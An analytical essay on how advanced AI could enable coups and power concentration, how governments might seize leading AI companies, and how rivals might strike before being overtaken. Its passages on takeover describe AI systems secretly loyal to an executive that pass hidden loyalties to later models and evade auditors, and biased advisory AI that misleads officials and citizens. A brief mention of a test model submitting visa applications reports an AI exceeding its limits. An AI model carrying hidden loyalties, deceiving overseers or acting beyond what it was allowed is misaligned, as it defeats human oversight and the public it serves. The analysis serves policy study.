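Orbach accepts Singh's theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion that some generals favoured became hopeless once the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station and announced their victory, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that an attempt in Ghana in 1967 failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination. Singh and these critics disagree about why people take sides, but on either account the outcome depends on many people the plotters don't control.

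### How AI could take their place

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence. They mean AI far more capable than any available when they wrote. It would surpass the best human experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots that replace soldiers. In the example above, someone who controlled machines equal to six of the ten units would need no commander's support. A smaller force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes overthrown a government while the rest of the army stayed out.

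AI could also help plotters coordinate support for a coup within the army. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever secretly controlled it could use every copy to tell them that the rest of the army already supported the coup.

The simplest of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so requiring military robots to obey the president may sound reasonable. Developers might also train the robots to obey the law, but not settle what they should do when the president gives an illegal order. A faster jump in AI software would leave less time to settle this, and generals who feared falling behind a foreign rival would want the robots immediately. But an army can't replace its soldiers until somebody has built the robots, so this danger might arrive well after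 the jump. A president could fill government offices with obedient AI much sooner, because office work doesn't require robots.

AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. Forethought thinks that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. At present, hiding a loyalty in a major AI system would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI did all the research, an executive could have it do this work too, with nobody watching, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next until a government or army bought one. A faster takeoff would allow more generations before anyone checked, and would leave auditors further behind. At ten times today's pace of progress, six-month-old auditing tools would be as outdated as five-year-old tools are now. Forethought expects detection to improve as well, but auditors would need AI about as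 good as the company's, and access to the model's training data and inner workings.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies may never release the models that are best at hacking or designing weapons. An executive or a president could demand unrestricted use of those models on grounds of productivity or national security. Once AI had replaced the research staff, few other people would have access. A jump in the pace of AI progress would widen the gap between the leading company and its rivals. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as efficient as its nearest rival's. If those gains came ten times as fast, the same lead would make it nearly 90 times as efficient.

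The three dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers obeyed every instruction could order them to build hidden loyalties into later systems, and exclusive access to the best models would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to find.

### Who might try, and by what route

Company leaders control how AI is trained but have no authority over troops. To seize power suddenly, they would need hidden loyalties in systems that the army had bought, hacking skills good enough to take over or disable those systems, or a force of their own. Forethought suggests that a company that already dominated industry might use its factories to make weapons. Building its own force is the only sudden route that doesn't require the army to have automated first. Today, raising a private army would take thousands of people and years of work, and the government would notice.

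Heads of government have less need for secrecy because they can openly ask for obedient systems, and an emergency gives them a reason to hurry. Military officials already command the weapons and may be among the few people allowed to use the best hacking tools. If Singh is right about rank, the most senior officers would also be best placed to persuade others that resistance was pointless.

An elected leader could take control more slowly by removing the checks on executive power one at a time. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have become less common, and concern about gradual takeovers has grown. AI would help such a leader because governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for offences that the authorities ignore in supporters. The leader could also replace the officials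 who run elections with loyal AI, and get better advice than anyone else on winning votes and exploiting loopholes. By the time the leader dissolved the legislature, few people might be in a position to object.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that much of this could be legal in the United States and wouldn't require AGI. The country already has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and constant AI-driven attacks could justify keeping emergency powers permanently. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases, but prosecutors using AI could pursue them all. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't limit how much the government can say, so a president could flood the public with personalised messages. In national security, AI decisions would be kept secret, and even the officials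 in charge couldn't explain them.

Rozenshtein's most far-reaching claim is about the president's control over government employees. Officials have considerable freedom because one person can't supervise millions of them. He imagines an AI trained to reproduce the president's preferences, which Lawfare calls "TrumpGPT", at work throughout the executive branch. All this is a prediction about how courts would rule, and he acknowledges that they have sometimes ruled against presidents in emergencies.

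Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars have since examined which checks such a government would weaken (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*). They point out that the law protects officials who refuse to do something illegal, and that a later president might prosecute those who comply. AI has neither incentive to refuse, and developers will probably build it to obey unless the law requires otherwise. Officials have also exposed many abuses by talking to the press, including the torture at Abu Ghraib, but government AI will keep secrets by default. AI might also carry out an unlawful policy before a court can hear the case and block it. The victims would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government. They might be unable to prove that the government was responsible, because an AI acting online needn't identify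 itself.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose AI in government, and they acknowledge that it has yet to transform the executive branch. Voters might reasonably want officials to obey the president they elected, but that obedience makes legal and illegal orders equally easy to carry out.

American law has also been moving in the president's favour. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a precedent that for ninety years had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI over about two years and classed several hundred of them as "high-impact", though the count doesn't measure how much authority the systems have.

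### Concentration without a coup

A few people might end up making all the important decisions without overthrowing anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems match human AI researchers in 2029. Rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

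By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the compute that American AI runs on, but the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the plan is quietly dropped. The models are subtly biased towards Apex, and no outsider has AI good enough to detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger are told that it serves the national interest. By 2035, the executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to because its decisions already favor them.

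80,000 Hours describes three forces in such a future. People might use AI to seize control of institutions. Some might become rich enough to ignore institutions, while governments that no longer depended on citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to serve them. And most people might become unable to understand what was happening and organise against it. The experts it consulted disagree about which force matters most.

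The story depends on hidden bias, so it involves some wrongdoing. The bias would also have to go unexposed for six years, through a presidential election and two midterms, which is a lot to assume. But unlike a coup, the story has no single day when soldiers or judges would have to choose a side.

### How seriously experts take the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level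 was by 2030. The most severe risks, by average rating, were:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure among developers and states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

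Centralised power ranked fourth, but the top four are practically tied. The 95% confidence interval for the chance that it causes a catastrophe is 12.1% to 24.8%. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included centralised power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

The 18% figure covers more than AI-enabled coups. Its category includes any concentration of power and resources through AI, even an unfair division of the benefits. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, damage to democracy on a global scale, or $100 billion in losses, which is a low threshold for economic harm. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their panel consisted of risk specialists, who tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The study shows that many specialists worry about centralised power, but it doesn't measure how likely a coup is.

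### What could stop a takeover

Courts, opposition parties and rival companies could also use AI to detect a plot or organise resistance. Forethought agrees that a takeover would be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, but expects access to be unequal. Governments have good reasons to keep the best hacking and weapons systems away from the public, but doing so also withholds those systems from most of the people who might need to resist. O'Keefe and colleagues add that Congress will find it harder than a president to put AI to use quickly, because its many members have competing interests.

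80,000 Hours describes several ways access to AI might stay more equal. An intelligence explosion might never start, or might stall and let others catch up. Competition might push companies to keep releasing better models to ordinary customers. Rival companies could also check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army that bought from several companies would be harder for any one company to subvert.

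Equal access to AI offers much less protection against AI that is openly loyal to a president. A court with excellent AI might rule within minutes that an order was illegal, but the ruling would change nothing if the loyal AI obeyed the president anyway.

A plot might also fail because staff refused to take part or told the press. This is a serious obstacle early on, while engineers still train the models and officers still command the troops. Forethought responds that leaders could replace these people before asking for anything objectionable. Replacing staff with cheaper software is legal and looks like ordinary cost-cutting. If the replacement took a decade, legislators would have time to ask who would refuse illegal orders in future, but if AI capabilities jumped within months, they might not ask until the staff had gone.

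Developers could build AI that refuses to help with a coup and alerts independent people if someone asks it to. The hard part is deciding what it should do when the law is unclear. If it accepts its user's reading of the law, a leader with clever lawyers can persuade it to do almost anything. If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup of its own. If it relies on its own judgement, someone may find a loophole its developers missed. Forethought recommends testing systems on as many disputed cases as possible, but a fast takeoff might not leave enough time for this.

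A determined leader could try to remove such safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't on its own rewrite a contract with an AI company, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. That seems plausible for an executive who comes to control a very powerful system without planning to, but it is less reassuring about a president who already wants to stay in office illegally.

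Critics could rightly object that some of these scenarios assume an extreme lead in AI. Hacking an entire army, raising a secret force or hiding an AI's secret loyalty from every auditor would probably require AI far better than anyone else's. A company whose rivals were a few weeks behind might never gain such a lead, and even software 90 times as efficient wouldn't necessarily be able to defeat an army. But a president who legally commanded obedient machines, or who gradually removed checks on presidential power, wouldn't need a lead over other developers.

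A government could also create an extreme lead by merging the top AI developers into one national project. Such a project might be more secure and face less pressure to race, but no comparable company would be left to audit its systems. The army would also depend on a single supplier, whose hidden loyalties or security flaws could affect every weapon at once. Forethought therefore advises governments against centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

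## The view that governments would take over the leading firm

A company with the best AI would have its staff, offices and data centres in some country, subject to that country's laws. Many people who expect a fast takeoff therefore think a government would take control of the leading company by buying it, merging it with its rivals or giving it orders it can't refuse.

The argument starts from the fact that a company can't hide a large data centre, which can use as much electricity as a city, or quickly move one abroad. The company could copy its models to another country within hours, but they would be of little use without enough chips there to run them. The state controls the border, the police and the army. It also runs the courts, which a company needs to enforce contracts and defend its property. As long as AI companies have no armed forces, they would lose any open confrontation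 with the state.

### From a Manhattan Project to part-ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies would convince officials that AI was a decisive military technology. The companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

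Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he doubts that a private company could protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights and was catching up.

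Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI companies on such a project much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the state. The government wouldn't have to own anything. He points out that this would give companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since they make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

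His two precedents suggest very different speeds of government response. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his experiments, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. In 2020, Congress appropriated more than 10% of national income within weeks of officials dismissing the coronavirus. A response as slow as the one to Einstein's warning would come too late in a takeoff that lasted months.

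Later proposals have dealt with parts of this plan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for example, concentrates on security. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, though outsiders can't verify this. It also warns that even a national project would be hard to secure, and notes that a commission advising Congress on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

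By 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits, according to Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Thierer opposes all of this. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation.

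### What the government can compel

The US government can order an AI company to stop doing something within hours. Its powers to make the company do something are much weaker, and its powers to run the company are weaker still.

Export controls are the fastest tool. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 it used one against an AI model for the first time.

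The law probably doesn't allow this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer never receives its weights or code, so the company arguably hasn't exported the technology. The Commerce Department itself has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. Its best reply may be that foreigners can use a model's answers to train a copy (distillation). But even if courts accepted this argument, an export control would only let officials restrict who could have the model, not decide what the company did with it.

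The government can also refuse to buy from a company and make its contractors do the same. In 2026, the Defense Department used a 2018 law on supply-chain security to ban Anthropic. It issued the formal order four days after announcing the ban and allowed 180 days for removing the company's products. A banned company loses customers, but it can accept the loss and keep operating.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to making a company work for the state, because it lets the president require firms to put government orders first. President Trump invoked it on 27 March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Twelve days later the company had a contract for 30,000, which it finished delivering at about the end of August. It is unclear whether the Act would also let the government demand an AI model without its developer's restrictions. Dario Amodei said in February 2026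 that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic for this purpose and to label the company a security risk. He called the threats contradictory, since the label implied that Anthropic's AI was dangerous and using the Act implied that it was essential.

Emergency powers give a president limited legal authority to take over a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry overnight to prevent a strike, and left the existing managers to run the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he needed authority from Congress. Today's main economic emergency law lets the president block dealings with foreigners, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls.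 A president could still seize a company before a court ruled, and in a fast takeoff eight weeks might be long enough for the seizure to serve its purpose.

Antitrust law can break up a company, but it is the slowest tool. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the trial began in September 2023. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and announced remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the complaint. He barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition. ChatGPT didn't exist when the case began. Google appealed in January 2026.

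The government could gain a lasting say in the leading firm by buying enough voting shares. In August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, and fifteen days later the company agreed to give the government a stake of about 10%, without a board seat. In 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, then worth about $43 billion, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Buying half of both OpenAI and Anthropic at their November valuations would cost about $1.2 trillion, a sixth of what the federal government spends in a year. The Constitution would require fair compensation even if the government took the shares from unwilling owners.

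| Tool | What it can compel | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Withholding a model from foreigners | Hours |
| Procurement ban | Removing a firm's products from government work | 4 days to order, 180 days to carry out |
| Defense Production Act | Giving government orders priority | 12 days to a contract, 5 months to deliver |
| Emergency seizure | Temporary control of a firm | Overnight, but reversed after 8 weeks |
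| Antitrust | Changes in conduct, or a break-up | Nearly 5 years, before appeals |
| Ownership | Whatever the purchased votes allow | 15 days for a minority stake without a board seat |

### Who gave way in 2026

The government used the first two tools against Anthropic in 2026, with different results. At 5:21pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released days earlier, from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone by midnight, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts.

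The two sides still disagree about why this happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that this method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the method could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

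The government then relented too. It let some American organisations use Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side disclosed what had changed, so Anthropic may have made large concessions or almost none.

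OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to, though Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". The official scheme for checking new models is voluntary. An executive order from June lets developers share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments hadn't needed to review the June letter. A few officials could therefore make a voluntary scheme nearly compulsory.

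Anthropic and the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful use". On 27 February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

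Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. A judge in California ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, even if the supplier has no bad motive. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, but the ban remained in force, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

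Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost a customer. The whole contract was worth about 0.3% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue, though the ban also costs it business with defence contractors. The ruling may matter more in the long run. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use this law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

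The White House accord of 29 September required no one to give up much. The Associated Press reported that day that Trump and six companies had agreed on standards for how the companies would police themselves, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The government asked for less than at least one company had offered. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures.

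Trump followed the accord with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Trump didn't say what powers it would have.

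*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. It is also building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, and has warned them that it won't tolerate "delayed notification". Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

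On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the department's task force will also advise on promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

These measures fall far short of a Manhattan Project. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, and that risk is a reason to leave the companies alone as long as they are winning. Aschenbrenner's project would need trillions of dollars from Congress, where new Democratic majorities are likely to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) points out. But Aschenbrenner's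 deadline hasn't passed, and he was right that national security officials would intervene against a leading developer before AGI arrived.

The June order worked because Anthropic was selling its models to the public. Kokotajlo imagines a company that keeps its best model for itself, and a ban on distribution would have very little effect on such a company.

### How Britain took over the East India Company

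Britain took 85 years to bring the English East India Company fully under control after it had become a political power. The company began in 1600 with a royal charter and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It came to dominate Bengal after its troops won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century, its army had about 200,000 soldiers.

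Parliament got its first real opportunity to take control of the East India Company in 1772, when the company nearly went bankrupt and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general for the company's territories and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about governing them. An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of the company's political and military decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833, leaving it to administer India for the Crown. After a major rebellion in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown.

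In 1783 the company campaigned against a bill that would have given control of its affairs to commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the House of Lords rejected it under pressure from the king, who then dismissed the government.

The comparison with the East India Company suggests that states gain control of a company when it needs something from them. The Company needed government loans, and from 1793 it needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. AI companies have no charter that expires, and they raise their capital from private investors.

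In other ways the United States has a much easier task than Parliament had. AI companies have no soldiers, and their headquarters and many of their data centres are inside the United States. The East India Company had an army in India, and a letter from London to Calcutta could take six months. But the company's power grew over generations, so Parliament could pass a weak law, see that it had failed and try again ten years later, while a government facing a fast takeoff might get only one attempt.

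### When the state depends on the company

A government can't easily punish a company it relies on. Hegseth found an urgent need to remove Anthropic's models, but his department still allowed six months to do it. Anthropic was only one of several suppliers, and this was at 2026 levels of use. If a single company's AI ran the country's cyber defences, tax collection and military planning, and no rival could replace it, turning the AI off might hurt the government more than the company.

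Economic dependence could have a similar effect. Rozenshtein thinks both sides wanted to end the June dispute quickly, and that the government was worried a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Both concerns would be stronger if AI produced much of the country's growth.

A government might come to depend less on the company's staff. Today a government that seized an AI developer would get chips and model weights, but the researchers could resign, and progress would slow. If AI did all the research, the government could carry on without the researchers, unless the AI was secretly loyal to the company's executives.

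Supporters of a government project can answer that these are reasons to act early. Aschenbrenner would rather the government take over a couple of years before an intelligence explosion than in the middle of one, because officials would need that time to improve security and merge the companies. But to act that early, a government would have to take over some of the country's most valuable companies based on a forecast, and if it waited for proof, it might already depend on them.

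### Whether a takeover would make power more concentrated

If a government took over the leading company, the people who controlled the army and the police would also control the most capable AI. Thierer objects even to milder forms of state control, such as partial ownership. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would start deciding which firms deserved support and what they should build. He also sees a threat to free speech and political freedom. He would rather address AI's problems through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

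Sacks has a similar fear about governments. While he was Trump's AI czar, he said he worried less about *The Terminator* than about George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches everyone and rewrites the past. Yet he defended the June order as a last resort against a company that wouldn't cooperate. People who distrust state control may still support it when their own side is in power, and each use of a tool like the export letter makes it easier for the next government to use it.

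Part-ownership could also corrupt the government's relationship with the firm. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake looks more like a payment to stop Trump attacking the company than a dividend for the public. A government with shares in one developer would profit from protecting it against rivals, including in antitrust cases.

*Against Aschenbrenner* criticises the national security argument itself. It compares Aschenbrenner's essays to the accounts of danger that have led great powers to put their own security ahead of threats to all of humanity. On this view, describing AI as a weapon that America must get first makes a government project seem inevitable, which discourages people from seriously considering a pause or an international agreement.

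Aschenbrenner responds to fears about state power by arguing that the realistic alternative is a chief executive with the same power and fewer constraints. Elections, courts and legislatures have restrained governments for centuries, while he says AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was writing a few months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. He adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons. As checks on the project he proposes, Congress would be involved, the Senate would confirm key officials, and allied democracies would take part. Companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

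Aschenbrenner and Thierer are partly imagining different speeds of AI development. Thierer objects to what years of political management would do to an industry. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed slowly, but he proposes a government takeover for a period in which the situation changes every week.

The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's reply is his trust in existing checks on the state. He lists generals' ability to refuse illegal orders as one of these checks, but it would disappear if AI replaced the generals, just as he expects AI to replace most of a company's staff.

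## The view that rival states would strike or threaten before being overtaken

Foreign governments would have to respond to a jump in AI capability whether or not the leading company had been taken over by its own government. If the United States seemed a few months from an overwhelming advantage, China's leaders would have to decide whether to try to stop it. They could spy, bargain, sabotage American data centres, or start a *preventive war*, which a state fights because it expects to be weaker later.

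### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains that if one country has an 80% chance of winning, the two could divide what they dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

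One reason is secrecy. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff estimated that his country had about a 50 percent chance of beating Russia if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan had better intelligence but couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and real evidence would have revealed Japan's plans. Governments would face the same problem with AI, since one that demonstrated its best hacking system would show its rival what to defend against.

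The other reason is that no court or police force can make a powerful state keep its promises. A rising state may offer, even sincerely, to treat its rival well in future in return for peace now. But once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and both sides know this. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, even if it never invaded Germany or Austria. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so hard to enforce that it wasn't worth proposing.

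In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power can make war rational even when both sides know everything about each other.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 every year. A war gives the winner all future benefits but destroys a share d of them. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning now, p′ its chance next year, and δ the weight it puts on next year compared with this year. For the declining state, war now is worth

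p(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

and peace is worth at most

1 + δp′(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

The 1 is this year's entire benefit, which the rising state could give to the declining state to keep the peace. From next year on, the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, so the declining state can expect no more than a war would be worth to it then.

If δ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and p = 0.5, war now is worth 4 to the declining state, and peace is worth at most 1 + 7.2p′. If p′ is below about 0.42, no offer the rising state can make this year will prevent war.

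| Declining state's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 48% | 20% | 4.0 | 4.5 | Peace |
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 20% | 4.0 | 3.2 | War |
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.3 | Peace |
| Falls from 50% to zero | 90% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |

A fall from 50% to 30% in one year causes war, but the same fall spread evenly over ten years does not. The declining state could keep losing two points a year until it reached zero without having a good reason to fight. With these numbers, it can tolerate a loss of about eight points a year. If the states bargained every month and were just as patient, the limit would be about two thirds of a point a month, which is the same annual rate. If a takeoff shifted the military balance by two points a month, the loss would be three times that limit.

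The war in the second row is wasteful for both sides. If the rising state could commit to handing over 0.4 every year, the declining state would do as well as it would by fighting, and the rising state would get 6 in total instead of the 4 it can expect from war.

The eight-point limit depends on who sets the terms after the shift. The formula above follows Fearon in assuming that the rising state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, and with the same numbers it would accept a fall to about 17%. A state with far better AI than its rival would probably dictate terms, so Fearon's assumption seems to fit a fast takeoff better.

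In the table's last two rows, war destroys 90% of everything, as a nuclear war might. Peace then holds even if the declining state expects to be helpless next year. This is reassuring about an all-out war between the United States and China, but the weaker state would have to give up nearly all its influence without a fight, and real governments might gamble to avoid that loss.

The rising state could also give away part of its new strength. When European powers gained territory, they used to let their rivals make compensating gains. Similarly, a country with the best AI could sell chips to its rival or give it access to the leading models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that very advanced AI might also help states make binding commitments. That could solve the problem AI had created, though the help might come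 too late.

Few historical cases can test the theory. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to trigger preventive war as "exceedingly rare". An intelligence explosion could produce such a shift, but only if better AI quickly turned into military power.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that feared being overtaken might attack a rival's AI project instead of fighting a full war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

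Under MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a reason to do so whether or not they think the project will go well. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this already describes the position of the United States and China, because data centres are easy to attack and no treaty is needed. They set out a series of increasingly serious steps:

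| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages and hack its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, spoil training runs, or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

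Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

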